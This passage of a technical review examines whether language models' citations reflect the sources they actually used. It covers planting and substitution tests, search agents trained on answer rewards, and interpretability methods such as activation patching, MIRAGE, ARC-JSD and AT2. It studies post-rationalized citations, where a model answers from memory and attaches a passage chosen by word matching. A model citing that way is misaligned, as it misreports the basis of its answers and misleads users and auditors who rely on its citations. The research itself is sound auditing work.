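Khan and Bhuyan base their estimate that one citation in seven is unfaithful on the middle column. That rate fits NQ and HAGRID but not QAMPARI, which also draws on Wikipedia and has a rate of one in eleven. Like the 57%, the estimate counts claims whose citation moved after an edit, so it does not measure how many citations were unfaithful before the edit.

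The right-hand column is better evidence of word matching. Khan and Bhuyan say that an edited passage shares only the planted words with the claim, but this isn't always true of passages retrieved for the same question. For 186 of the 499 NQ questions, all five passages came from a single document, so an uncited passage could easily have supported the claim before the edit. A passage from another question almost never does, yet the model still cited one in about a tenth of the NQ trials.

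The RAGTruth rate is much lower than the others, although the prompt and the scoring were the same. RAGTruth has web text and longer answers, and Khan and Bhuyan can't say which of these explains the difference. A rate measured on one collection of documents therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate on another.

The control shows how often the model cites the unaltered passage, but not how often it would cite the passage with four unrelated words added. An abrupt fragment at the end of a passage might attract a citation whatever it contains. Khan and Bhuyan always planted the words at the end, and they acknowledge that this mixes the effect of the words with any effect of their position. As a second control, an auditor could plant unrelated words of the same length and vary where they go.

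### When the model already cites the passage

The control makes the most difference when the planted passage is one that the model already cites for another sentence. Khan and Bhuyan had 69 such trials on NQ. After planting, the model cited the passage somewhere in its answer in 58 of them. Without planting, it cited the passage in all 69, because they had selected passages that the original answer cited. The subtraction gives:

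58/69 − 69/69 = 84.1% − 100% = −15.9 percentage points

Planting appeared to make the model cite the passage less often. But the score could only fall, because every trial began with a passage that the model cited, and any edit can change an answer. Differences on the other three datasets ranged from −10.4 to −21.1 points. Without the control, the raw rates of 79% to 90% would have looked like severe post-rationalization.

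The control doesn't cancel the 55% from Wallat and colleagues, even though that figure comes from the same kind of passage, because they counted a citation only if the model attached it to the same statement. The 58 and the 69 include citations anywhere in the answer. Khan and Bhuyan also scored the same 69 trials by sentence, and the model cited the passage for the planted claim in 9 trials with planting and in none without it. This increase of 13.0 points is the fairer comparison with the 55%.

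Nobody has measured a control for the 55%. In more than a third of those trials, the old statement did not reappear after the edit, so Command R+ was not giving stable answers. It also gave about three citations per statement, so it might sometimes have cited the passage without any planting. The effect of planting in those trials is therefore at most 55%, and may be smaller.

Discarding the trials in which the statement changed doesn't solve this. In Khan and Bhuyan's control runs, the four words chosen for planting appeared in 60% to 74% of the new answers without being planted, only because the model repeated itself.

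### What a moved citation is evidence of

Post-rationalization means answering from memory and then finding a passage that fits. The planting test examines only the second step. In the Joker case, the answer that Ledger played the role may have come from the model's memory, or it may have come from passage 1 on both runs. If the model then chose the citation marker by matching words, the citation would have moved either way.

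A model that answers from memory can also pass the test, and a model that reads its sources can fail it because the edited passage has become a source. The rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of unfaithful citations.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a moved citation might be a reasonable response to the prompt. They told the model to answer only from the passages, and after planting, the edited passage does contain the claim's words. They did not check a sample by hand to see how often a moved citation was reasonable. Even the Joker example is debatable, because passage 4 is about the Joker and now ends with "Heath Ledger plays the", so a reader could fill in "Joker". Passage 1 was still a much better source, but the model stopped citing it.

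Citations that move to random passages are harder to justify, because no reader would take a State of the Union address with an actor's name at the end as evidence about *Rocky*. Some citations do move to such passages, which suggests that word matching has some influence on where the model places them. This is consistent with *How Do LLMs Cite?*, which found that citation decisions inside one model relied on shallow cues such as matching names.

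Word matching often picks a good passage, so ordinary audits can miss that a model is choosing its citations this way. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) compared BM25, a search formula based on shared words, with language models at finding the passage that supports an answer. On the half of items where the answer and its source shared the most words, BM25 and the best language model were both right 88.6% of the time. On the other half, BM25 was right 49% of the time and the language model 64%.

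Word overlap does little to distinguish passages that support a claim from passages that contradict it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same paper measured an average overlap of 0.064 between scientific claims and evidence that supported them, and 0.055 between claims and evidence that refuted them. If a hospital's assistant places citations by matching words and recommends 10 mg of a drug, it could easily cite a passage saying that doctors should no longer prescribe 10 mg. A support check should catch this mistake, although the checkers that Abbas and colleagues tested did badly on contradictions about details such as dates.

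A substitution test on the same claims would help check for the first part of post-rationalization. If a model still gives the true name after a false one replaces it in the source, and its citations are also easy to move, post-rationalization is much more likely, though the model may have read the false name and rejected it.

### Agents trained to give correct answers

Search agents learn to search, read and answer through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when an automatic checker finds its final answer correct. Khan and Bhuyan tested whether this training also makes an agent's citations harder to move. They compared three agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, with Qwen2.5-7B, the model all three were trained from.

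These agents had little incentive to cite well. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) describes the rewards for Search-R1 and ReSearch as depending mainly on the final answer. R-Search gets additional rewards for steps in its search.

The table shows how often each model's citation moved to an uncited passage after planting.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
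|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Search-R1 and ReSearch differ from the original model by a few points in either direction, while R-Search is higher on all four datasets. Only R-Search's difference on RAGTruth is statistically reliable. That difference was not reliable when Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in random passages instead, so the evidence that R-Search is worse is fairly weak.

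Khan and Bhuyan estimate that their samples gave them an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 percentage points. On NQ and HAGRID, training would have had to halve the rate for them to be likely to notice, and on QAMPARI it would have had to cut the rate by about three-quarters. They could detect a change of 3.0 points on RAGTruth because it has more claims, but its rate was already so low that there was little room for improvement. The results are good evidence that the training didn't produce a large improvement on the Wikipedia datasets. They don't support the paper's stronger statement that training the model "teaches it nothing about citing honestly", because a reduction of a quarter could have gone unnoticed.

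The comparison also can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Unlike the original model, the agents had extra training on search data, and the comparison included no model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning. Search-R1 had also trained on NQ questions, although the other three datasets were new to all the agents.

The agents had also been trained to search over several turns, but in this test they got five fixed passages and had to answer once. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The models' rates therefore come from partly different sets of questions. Khan and Bhuyan fixed the passages so that differences in searching would not affect the comparison, and they say the result may not hold for agents that search for themselves.

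There is some evidence that training on correct answers can weaken the link to sources in that setting. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) reports that Search-R1 raised accuracy on all seven question sets tested, but on one of them, Bamboogle, the share of correct answers with supporting evidence fell from 84.0% to 42.9%. The paper measured evidence, not citations, so it doesn't show whether Search-R1's citations would follow planted words. But it suggests that over half of the correct answers on Bamboogle had nothing in the retrieved text that a citation could correctly point to. A support check could catch a citation on one of those answers without planted words.

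## Looking inside the model at how a citation is produced

The removal, substitution and planting tests change the prompt and compare the outputs, so they can't distinguish between two internal processes that produce the same text. In the Berlin example, they can't show whether the model copied the word from passage 1 in the original run. Someone with access to the model's weights can study that run directly by reading the numbers the model computed while producing its answer, or by changing some of them without changing the prompt.

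### Activation patching

A language model processes text in layers. It keeps a list of numbers for every token, and each layer adds to those numbers through two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each token separately. A component's output on a particular run is its activation. After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token and converts these scores into probabilities.

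Activation patching moves activations between two runs to find out which components a behavior depends on:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect and make the model behave differently.
2. Run both and save the activations.
3. Run one prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one from the other run.
4. Measure how far the output moves toward that of the other run.

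In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Ian van Dort and Maria Heuss used this method to find the components that make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct add a citation. They ran each question from PopQA, a dataset of questions about single facts, once with a short document containing the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with a distractor, a randomly chosen sentence with the same structure about something else. The prompt instructed the model to cite the document if it was relevant, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation. It also supplied the start of the answer, for example "The capital of Uganda is".

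Once the answer is complete, the model can open a citation with "[" or end the sentence with a period. The researchers measured its preference as the logit of "[" minus the logit of the period, and put the result of each patch on a common scale:

score = (patched difference − distractor difference) / (relevant difference − distractor difference)

A score of 0 means the model behaves as it does with the distractor, and 1 means it behaves as it does with the relevant document. The numbers below are invented.

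| Run | Logit difference | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant document | 3.0 | 1 |
| Distractor | −2.0 | 0 |
| Distractor, with one activation from the relevant run | −0.5 | (−0.5 + 2.0) / 5.0 = 0.30 |
| Relevant document, with one activation from the distractor run | −0.1 | (−0.1 + 2.0) / 5.0 = 0.38 |

A difference of 3.0 makes "[" about 20 times as likely as the period, and −2.0 makes the period about 7 times as likely as "[". In the third row, one component restores 30% of the preference for citing, but the period is still more likely, so the model would not cite. In the fourth row, corrupting one component removes 62% of the preference. A score is therefore a share of the gap between two runs, and restoring or corrupting a component with a sizable score may not change the text.

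### What makes the model cite

Van Dort and Heuss found that many heads and MLPs contribute to producing citations, and that no single head does so alone. The behavior is much easier to break than to restore. Corrupting one head in layer 15 removed over 60% of it, while restoring any single head typically recovered between 10% and 30%. We would expect this if several conditions must all hold before the model cites.

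The first of these conditions is a match between names. In the earliest layer, an MLP adds information to the model's representation of "Uganda" in the document. Later components pass this information to the word "Uganda" in the question. The question is identical in both runs, but swapping the activation at that word could restore or break the citation. The activation therefore seems to record that the document mentions the subject of the question. Components in layers 10 to 20 process this signal, and later ones raise the score of "[" relative to the period. The measure can't show whether those late components raise the score of "[" or only lower the score of the period.

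The researchers then multiplied the outputs of the components they had found, to see whether this would correct mistakes. Multiplying by 1.2 produced more than 90% of the citations that the model had wrongly left out, with almost no effect on its answers. Multiplying by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 citations that it should not have made. This is good evidence that the components control citing. But when the researchers scaled them up across the whole PopQA set, the model cited more relevant documents and also slightly more irrelevant ones. Scaling up the components makes the model cite more, but it doesn't make a citation depend more on where the answer came from.

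They also applied the scaling to 6,808 Hotpot QA questions, counting an answer's citations as correct only if it cited all the required documents and no others. The share of answers with correct citations rose from 0.1% to 2.4%. The number of answers that were both right and correctly cited rose from 4 to 124, which is still less than 2% of the questions. Some of the failures were formatting errors, such as writing "from Document 1" instead of a marker.

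### Does citing run separately from answering?

Van Dort and Heuss argue that a heuristic process can generate the citation in parallel with the answer. They reasoned that if the model cited a document because it had taken "Kampala" from it, the model's internal state at that word should be central to the decision to cite that document, but that position was not among the most decisive.

The evidence for a parallel process is weaker than the paper's discussion suggests. Showing that two processes are separate requires tracing both, and this study did not map how the model produces its answers, a limitation noted in its conclusion. Finding "Uganda" in the document could be the first step both in copying "Kampala" from it and in citing it, in which case the citation might be reasonably faithful. The Hotpot QA results also hint at some overlap. Scaling up the citation components raised the share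 of correct answers from 55% to 64%, which would be surprising if those components played no part in answering.

The paper is also not entirely consistent about the role of the answer token. It describes the late layers as assembling the decision at that position, and its summary treats a correct answer token as necessary for a citation. Because the model must predict "[" from the last token before it, late-layer activity there is unavoidable. The finding is presumably that the state at the answer token matters little before the late layers.

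The choice of distractors also limits the claim about shallow matching. A random sentence almost never names Uganda, so in these pairs a matching name was a nearly perfect guide to relevance, and the model had no need to check anything more. A better test would add a third kind of document, one that names Uganda but not its capital, such as a sentence saying that Uganda exports coffee. If the model answered "Kampala" from memory and cited that document, the matching would be shallow, because the document doesn't support the answer.

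The experiment was also narrow. The researchers tested one model on single-fact questions, gave it one document at a time, and wrote the opening of its answer themselves. They mapped the components on examples that shared one template and in which the two runs had clear, opposite preferences. A model that writes a paragraph from five passages has to decide which passage to cite as well as whether to cite, and the experiment doesn't cover how it chooses among passages.

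The paper proposes tracing how the model answers and how it cites, then comparing the two. That comparison would be the most useful result for an auditor because it could settle the Berlin case. Until someone makes it, the study is evidence that a citation can depend on simple cues, but it can't be used to certify or reject any particular citation.

### MIRAGE

Other researchers have generated citations from a model's internals instead of using the markers the model writes. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) do this with a two-step method called MIRAGE, described in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*.

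The first step finds the words in the answer that depend on the retrieved documents. For each token, the method computes the model's next-token probabilities twice, once with all the documents in the prompt and once with none. It uses KL divergence to measure how far apart the two distributions are, and counts tokens with a large divergence as context-sensitive.

The second step traces each of those tokens to a document. The method finds what the model would have written without the documents, then identifies which words in the documents push the model toward the token it actually wrote. It does this by computing a gradient for each word, which measures how much the output would change if the model's representation of that word changed slightly. The method cites the documents that contain the words with the largest gradients, either the top three or the top 5%.

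The first step removes all the documents at once, so it should flag the village's founding year even though passages A and B both state it. Like other removal tests, it will probably leave the Berlin claim uncited even if the model copied it.

Qi and colleagues first compared MIRAGE with human judgments on 1,144 examples in five languages. It agreed with people 83.4% of the time without tuning and 86.7% after tuning on 142 labelled examples. An entailment checker agreed 68.0% of the time, or 84.2% when they first translated everything into English. On ELI5, they replaced the citations that two small models had written in their answers with citations from MIRAGE, then scored both sets with an entailment checker.

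| Model | Citations from | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr β 7B | The model's own markers | 41.4 | 24.3 | 30.6 |
| Zephyr β 7B | MIRAGE, top 5% | 44.7 | 46.5 | 45.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B Chat | The model's own markers | 37.9 | 19.8 | 26.0 |
| LLaMA 2 7B Chat | MIRAGE, top 5% | 26.2 | 29.1 | 27.6 |

MIRAGE did much better for Zephyr. For LLaMA 2, it found more of the supporting documents but was wrong more often. Both experiments measure whether documents support the answer, so MIRAGE can be marked wrong for correctly reporting that a model answered from memory and used no document.

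One of the paper's examples shows how easily support for a statement can be confused with use of a source. Zephyr wrote that entering a code on the keypad prevents false alarms. The document it cited says that the code stops the siren after a false alarm has started. The entailment checker missed the difference, while MIRAGE cited nothing, which the researchers count as correct. But Zephyr may have misread that document, in which case a method that measures use should cite it. The empty result would be right only if Zephyr used none of the documents, whether or not they support the statement.

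The threshold may also explain some empty results. Without tuning, MIRAGE flags a token if its gap is at least one standard deviation above the average for that answer. One sentence that depends heavily on a document can raise the threshold for the others. An answer written entirely from memory will usually still have a few flagged tokens, because the threshold is set relative to its own low average.

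MIRAGE needs the weights of the model that wrote the answer. An auditor could feed a commercial model's answer through an open model, but Qi and colleagues warn that this would probably affect the result's validity, because the open model would not naturally have written that text.

### ARC-JSD

ARC-JSD, the method Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Attributing Response to Context*, deletes one sentence of the context at a time, as leave-one-out does. At every position in the answer, it compares all of the model's next-token probabilities before and after the deletion, then adds up the differences. A leave-one-out score depends only on the probability of the words the model wrote.

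The measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1 bit. Suppose the model gives "Berlin" and "Bonn" probabilities of 0.5 each, and after a sentence is deleted it gives 0.5 each to "Berlin" and "Hamburg". The leave-one-out score for "Berlin" is zero because its probability hasn't changed. The JSD is 0.5 bits because the deleted sentence was the reason the model gave "Bonn" any probability. The JSD therefore includes influence on words the model never wrote, which is useful for studying the model but less clearly relevant to whether a claim came from a source.

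The researchers tested ARC-JSD on three question-answering datasets with four open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and later with two more models, one of which has 80 billion. They counted a result as correct if the top-scoring sentence was the one the dataset marks as supporting the answer. ARC-JSD was on average about 10.7% more accurate than the other methods, which included MIRAGE and ContextCite. It was up to three times faster, although ContextCite with 32 deletions takes less computation once the context has more than 32 sentences. As with MIRAGE, the reference labels show where the answer can be found, not what the model used.

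Li and colleagues recommend reporting that "no evidence passage was used" if every sentence scores below 0.02 bits. The warning is sensible, but the wording is too strong, because passages A and B would both score low for the village's founding year. It would be accurate to report that the model didn't need any single sentence.

ARC-JSD ranks sentences using only the model's output probabilities. A second stage looks inside the model by converting the output of each head and MLP into token probabilities (a technique called the logit lens) and measuring how much those probabilities change when the most important sentence is missing. The heads that change most are mostly in the later layers. Switching off the top ten shifted the output by 2.23 on the paper's measure, against 1.53 for ten random heads, but that gap is smaller than the reported spread of the random figure (±0.76). The paper also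 reports rank correlations above 1, which are impossible, in the check meant to confirm that it found the right components. Its sentence rankings are better supported than its account of the mechanism.

### Learning which attention heads to trust

The ContextCite experiments showed that attention weights averaged over all heads are an unreliable guide to which passages a model used. For each token the model writes, every head spreads a total weight of 1 over the earlier tokens. These weights are the most tempting internal evidence because the model computes them anyway, and a large weight on passage 1 seems to show that the model was drawing on it.

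Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, suggest that some attention heads are informative and others are not. In one of their examples, where Phi-3.5-mini answers a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, a head in layer 19 attended to the three distances mentioned in the answer, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to unrelated text.

Their method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each head. It takes 2,000 training examples, hides random halves of the input 32 times for each, and records how the probability of the answer changes. It then fits one coefficient per head so that the weighted attention predicts those changes:

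score of a source = Σ (coefficient of head) × (attention from that head to the source)

The training takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of a single run. The coefficients are specific to a model. Those for Phi-3.5-mini were concentrated in the middle layers, while those for Llama-3.1-8B were spread throughout.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested both models on four datasets of summaries and questions, with 400 examples each. AT2 consistently beat average attention and a gradient-based score, and it did about as well as fitting a ContextCite-style model to each answer with many deletions. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. AT2 worked nearly as well when trained on general instructions as when trained on the task itself. They also used it to attribute a reasoning model's answers to its written reasoning,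 which could help an auditor see whether an answer depends on a passage directly or through a note in the reasoning.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to images, predicting from attention how much hiding a region would change the output. It takes its attention data only from examples the model answered correctly, so the accuracy of its predictions needs to be checked separately for wrong answers, which an auditor would most want to trace.

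### Attention and gradients as evidence of use

Attention and gradients can both mislead when taken alone. A large attention weight means that a head could move information from a passage to the answer, but later components may not use that information. It may also have come from text before the passage, since by the middle layers the numbers stored at each token include information from earlier tokens. Jain and Wallace (2019), cited by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, found that attention weights could often be altered without much changing the output. The gradient can be close to zero even for a passage that the model used. If the passage and memory together have made the model almost certain of "Berlin", a slight change to the passage has almost no effect.

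AT2 avoids some of these problems because its designers calibrated it against real interventions. Its good results still show only that it predicts the effects of hiding text, not how it behaves when the model has two sources for the same answer. In the Berlin case, the heads that AT2 relies on might put heavy weight on "Berlin" in passage 1, which would give the passage a high score even though hiding it changes nothing. That score is an error by the standard removal checks, but it might be the first sign that the model copied the word from the passage.

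An auditor should test such a score with an intervention before reporting it as a finding. With access to the weights, the auditor can replace what those heads took from passage 1 with what they take when the passage says "Hamburg", and make no other change to the run. If the logit of "Hamburg" rises relative to that of "Berlin", the passage was influencing the answer through those heads. If the logits don't change, the attention was probably incidental, though the passage may still have influenced the answer through heads that the auditor didn't patch.

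## Telling memory from context when the model already knows the answer

Suppose that two passages, A and B, both say that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and the model answers "Berlin". In this invented example, the claim has these log-probabilities:

- −0.1 with both passages in the prompt
- −0.15 with only one, whichever it is
- −0.2 with neither

Deleting either A or B lowers the log-probability by 0.05, and deleting both lowers it by 0.1, so the passages together raised the probability of the answer only from 0.82 to 0.90. The Shapley value doesn't help either. It is 0.05 for each passage, because each adds 0.05 whether it goes in first or second, whereas it was 1.45 for each of the two passages about the village. Deleting the passages as a group revealed the dependence for the village, but it fails here because the model knows the answer. A model that copied "Berlin" from A and a model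 that ignored both passages could produce the same three numbers.

A model has usually memorized the answer to a question about a well-known fact. If many web pages state a fact, some are probably in the model's training data and some are probably in the collection the system searches. Brink and colleagues tested whether three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters could name people, places and other entities from Wikipedia passages without access to the passages. The models recalled roughly half.

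A fact's popularity roughly indicates how hard it will be to tell whether a claim came from memory or context. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) used monthly Wikipedia page views to estimate how often a fact appeared in a model's training data. Page views predicted how models responded when a passage contradicted the fact, but the stability of the fact's Wikidata entry did not independently predict this.

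Asking the question without passages is a more direct check, but the result depends on how you ask. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) found that small models could rarely write the name of a book's author or a company's founder. When the test instead compared the probabilities of the right name and a random wrong one, the models favored the right name at least half the time in every category. Guessing would also be right half the time, so the lowest scores are weak evidence that the models knew the name. Still, a model that knows too little to write an answer may know enough to make a passage's contribution look smaller.

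### Teaching models the facts on purpose

Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't be sure what a model learned from it. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller avoided this problem in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* by adding the knowledge themselves:

1. Fine-tune a model (train it further) on one collection of cybersecurity text, and keep a second collection out of its training.
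2. For each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, retrieve three relevant passages from each collection.
3. Shuffle the six passages and have GPT-4o join them into one document, keeping track of where each came from.
4. Score the passages with an attribution method, once on the original model and once on the fine-tuned one.

The experiments used Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. When the models answered without any passages, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B, so the models did learn the material. Three of the attribution methods (ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM) delete text and measure the effect. TokenShapley instead compares the model's internal representations of the answer with those of the passages.

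The researchers used four measures, all between 0 and 1:

- Selection quality is the combined score for necessity and sufficiency from the earlier comparison of attribution tools. It uses the original model, which hadn't trained on either collection.
- Ranking consistency is how well the order of the passages before fine-tuning matches the order afterwards, with most of the weight on the top ranks.
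- The preservation score is the harmonic mean of selection quality and ranking consistency, so it is low if either is low.
- Source separation is the share of passages that a method assigns to the right collection. Guessing gives 0.5.

Each cell in this table gives selection quality with three passages selected, then ranking consistency, then the preservation score.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
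|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.56 / 0.42 / 0.48 | 0.49 / 0.39 / 0.43 | 0.38 / 0.56 / 0.45 |
| TokenShapley | 0.13 / 0.43 / 0.20 | 0.53 / 0.42 / 0.47 | 0.45 / 0.46 / 0.45 |
| AttriBoT | 0.43 / 0.36 / 0.39 | 0.42 / 0.34 / 0.38 | 0.43 / 0.47 / 0.45 |
| TracLLM | 0.53 / 0.36 / 0.43 | 0.65 / 0.34 / 0.45 | 0.66 / 0.37 / 0.47 |

The researchers also tested selections of one and two passages, and TracLLM had the best selection quality in seven of the nine combinations of model and number of passages. On Qwen3-32B, its three passages recovered all the accuracy that the full document added, but removing them eliminated only 44% of that gain. The remaining passages could evidently replace much of what was removed, as with the two passages about the village.

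Ranking consistency was low everywhere, between 0.34 and 0.56. Two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.32 on average, so for TracLLM the rankings before and after fine-tuning were almost unrelated. Trinh and colleagues treat low consistency as a failure, but a model that has learned the facts needs the passages less, so a changed score may be correct if the goal is to find what the model used. Scores from the three deletion methods did fall after fine-tuning, while TokenShapley's hardly changed. The experiment did not include a model fine-tuned on unrelated text for comparison, so some of the reordering may come from fine-tuning in general.

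For source separation, the researchers converted each method's scores into labels. With AttriBoT and TokenShapley, for example, they labeled a passage as contributing through the context if it had at least an equal share of the total score, and as already covered by the model's memory otherwise. The best result was 0.52, from TokenShapley on Llama, and trying other thresholds didn't help.

This result is limited evidence about use because the labels record which collection a passage came from, not whether the model used it. The test also kept only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without any passages, so the model may not have needed any of the six. If so, a perfect detector of use could label all six as covered by memory and score exactly 0.5, because half of them came from the training collection. The result does show that a low removal score isn't a sign that a particular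 passage was in the training data.

### Ten detectors on the same claims

Abbas and colleagues used their substitution test to derive labels from what the model did, then checked whether ten detectors could predict those labels. The figures below are averages over their six models.

| What the detector measures | Detector | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Change at the disputed number when all passages are removed | Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.789 |
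| | Change in entropy | 0.788 |
| The same change over the whole sentence | ConSens | 0.699 |
| | Sentence log-probability | 0.669 |
| Contribution of individual passages | Sufficiency | 0.674 |
| | Leave-one-out, summed | 0.615 |
| | Leave-one-out, largest | 0.613 |
| | Necessity | 0.594 |
| Support, or preference between memory and passages | Entailment checker | 0.514 |
| | TrustMargin | 0.462 |

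Entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities are over the possible next tokens. If the model is already nearly certain that the Seljuk Empire began in 1037, entropy is low with or without the passages, and the small change suggests that the answer came from memory. If the model can't predict the date on its own, entropy is high until it is given a passage.

Measuring at the number works better than averaging over the sentence because only about one token in a dozen carries the disputed value, so averaging dilutes the signal. Removal scores do worse because, as in the Berlin example, the model can often get the value from another source. ContextCite, with 64 random deletions per claim, scored 0.507 on Qwen2.5-7B, slightly below plain leave-one-out at 0.541.

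The 0.79 average is slightly high because it includes the smallest model, which had only six memory claims. Without that model, the top two detectors average about 0.77. They also did worst on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, the two models that answered from memory most often. The researchers wrote their own versions of every method except ContextCite, so the table doesn't establish how well the other published tools work.

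The best detectors were also given the number to examine, which would not be known in a real audit. Scoring every number in an answer and taking the most suspicious one lowered the AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B from 0.760 to 0.668. The disputed number ranked as most suspicious in 51.3% of answers, compared with 26.3% by chance.

Flagging claims with such a detector is worthwhile only if enough of the flags are correct. If missing a memory claim is *c* times as bad as wrongly flagging a sound one, the share of correct flags must exceed 1 / (1 + *c*). When the two errors are equally bad, more than half the flags must be correct, and the best share the researchers achieved on any model was 45%. If a miss is five times as bad, the threshold falls to one in six. With that weighting, flagging the most suspicious 35% of claims on Qwen2.5-14B cut the weighted total of errors by 46%.

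### What the model knew and what it used

Detectors that used only the run with the passages did no better than guessing on the five larger models. The log-probability of the disputed number scored between 0.457 and 0.576 in that run, and between 0.673 and 0.811 in the run without the passages.

Suppose a model writes each of two claims with a probability of 0.95 when the passages are in the prompt. Without the passages, the first claim's probability falls to 0.80 and the second's to 0.01. The size of the drop also separates the claims, but only because their probabilities differ without the passages. An auditor therefore can't get this signal from the output probabilities of the original answer alone. Attention and hidden states might contain more information, but Abbas and colleagues didn't test them.

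Running the model without passages shows what it knows, but not whether it relied on that knowledge for a given claim. A detector with perfect information about what Qwen2.5-7B could recall would flag all 220 claims whose value the model knew, although the model followed the edited passages on 191 of them. The detector would catch 29 of the 35 memory claims, but 87% of its flags would be wrong and its AUROC would be about 0.67.

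The entropy detector scores higher than this overall, at 0.776, because it uses degrees of confidence. But it scores only 0.651 on the 220 claims the model already knew. It scores 0.812 on the claims the model couldn't recall, though only six of those came from memory. The 0.651 is the relevant figure for well-known facts, where it is hardest to tell whether the model relied on the source.

Even that figure comes from cases where the passage conflicted with the model's memory. A detector could predict perfectly which claims the model would keep when given a false passage, and still not show whether the model got the number from memory or from the passage when the two agreed.

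The scores can't replace the substitution test for estimating an overall rate either. Abbas and colleagues tried to infer the share of memory claims from the distribution of the scores alone, without labels, but the estimates were unstable and much too high. With 150 labelled claims, the error was still about 4 percentage points, roughly half of Qwen2.5-7B's actual rate of 8.2%.

### Why the support checkers scored at chance

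In Abbas and colleagues' data, the edited passages contradict the claims the model makes from memory (see the first section). So their explanation for the entailment checker's failure, that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it wrote, can't explain these data. On Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the claimed number for none of the 35 claims from memory, compared with 96.5% of the cited claims from the passages.

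A program that only searched the cited passage for the number would therefore have had an AUROC of about 0.98. The entailment checker got 0.532 on the same passages. The researchers tried four entailment models in total, and none did usefully better.

The experiment doesn't show that support checking in general fails on this data, because the number search, a crude support check, would have worked. On unedited passages, the number search would be as useless as any other support checker. The researchers could have tested this by running the checkers on the original answers and unedited passages, and using the substitution test only for the labels.

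The comparison table has a related problem. The explanation of the probability signals refers to passages that support the claim, which fits the original prompt but not the edited one. If the signals were computed on the original prompt, the table compares checkers that read edited text with detectors that used the original text.

Other research finds that such models handle numbers badly. *LoNLI* (2021) found that two widely used entailment models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, failed when the claim gave an incorrect count. *NumPert* (2025) altered numbers in claims given to fact-checking models and found all the leading models highly vulnerable to the changes. The checker in the Abbas study also had trouble recognizing support. It gave claims from the passages an average entailment score of only 0.214 out of 1, although nearly all the cited passages contained the number.

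Looking for contradictions instead of missing support doesn't solve this. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) compared claims with irrelevant Wikipedia pages and found that an entailment model predicted "contradiction" much more often than "entailment", although an irrelevant page neither contradicts nor entails a claim.

A general-purpose language model may be better with numbers, but it may also rely on what it learned in training instead of the passage. For example, it may approve the claim that the Seljuk Empire began in 1037 even though the passage says 1866. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tests for this in models that grade answers. It swaps the reference answer for a different one and measures how much the judge's accuracy changes. An auditor can test a support checker in the same way by pairing true claims with passages edited to contradict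 them and counting how many it approves. *Verify with Caution* (2025) recommends rechecking such evaluators on every new dataset, because evaluators with similar overall accuracy can make quite different kinds of errors.

### Probes on hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a run from the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes at each token). Brink and colleagues trained probes to predict whether an answer came from memory or from the passage, using their examples in which only one source was available.

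When the passage kept the name the model had to give, GPT-4o-mini removed a different name, so that a missing name wouldn't reveal the class. Each passage ended with a cue such as "The [description] is called", which the model had to complete. The researchers recorded the hidden states at the first token of the answer and trained a linear classifier on a weighted mix of the layers. There were 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of the three models.

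On examples from articles it hadn't seen, the probe had a macro-F1 of 0.91 to 0.92, where guessing gives about 0.5. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall and weights the two classes equally. Reading the last token of the entity instead raised the score to 0.94 to 0.96. Some of this performance comes from the text itself, because classifiers that saw only the passages, without the hidden states, scored 0.65 to 0.68.

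The probe also reached 92% to more than 99% accuracy on two other datasets. These scores are less impressive than they look. In one dataset every question came with a passage containing the answer, and in the other no question had a passage, so a probe that only detected passages would have done just as well. Three further controls are more useful:

- When the researchers paired facts the model knew with irrelevant passages, the probe labelled 92% of the answers as coming from memory. It therefore does more than detect a passage.
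- When an unrelated passage happened to contain the answer's words, accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B fell to 72%. A more complex probe fell to 54%.
- When the model knew the answer and the passage also stated it, the probe labelled 87.1% of the answers as coming from the passage.

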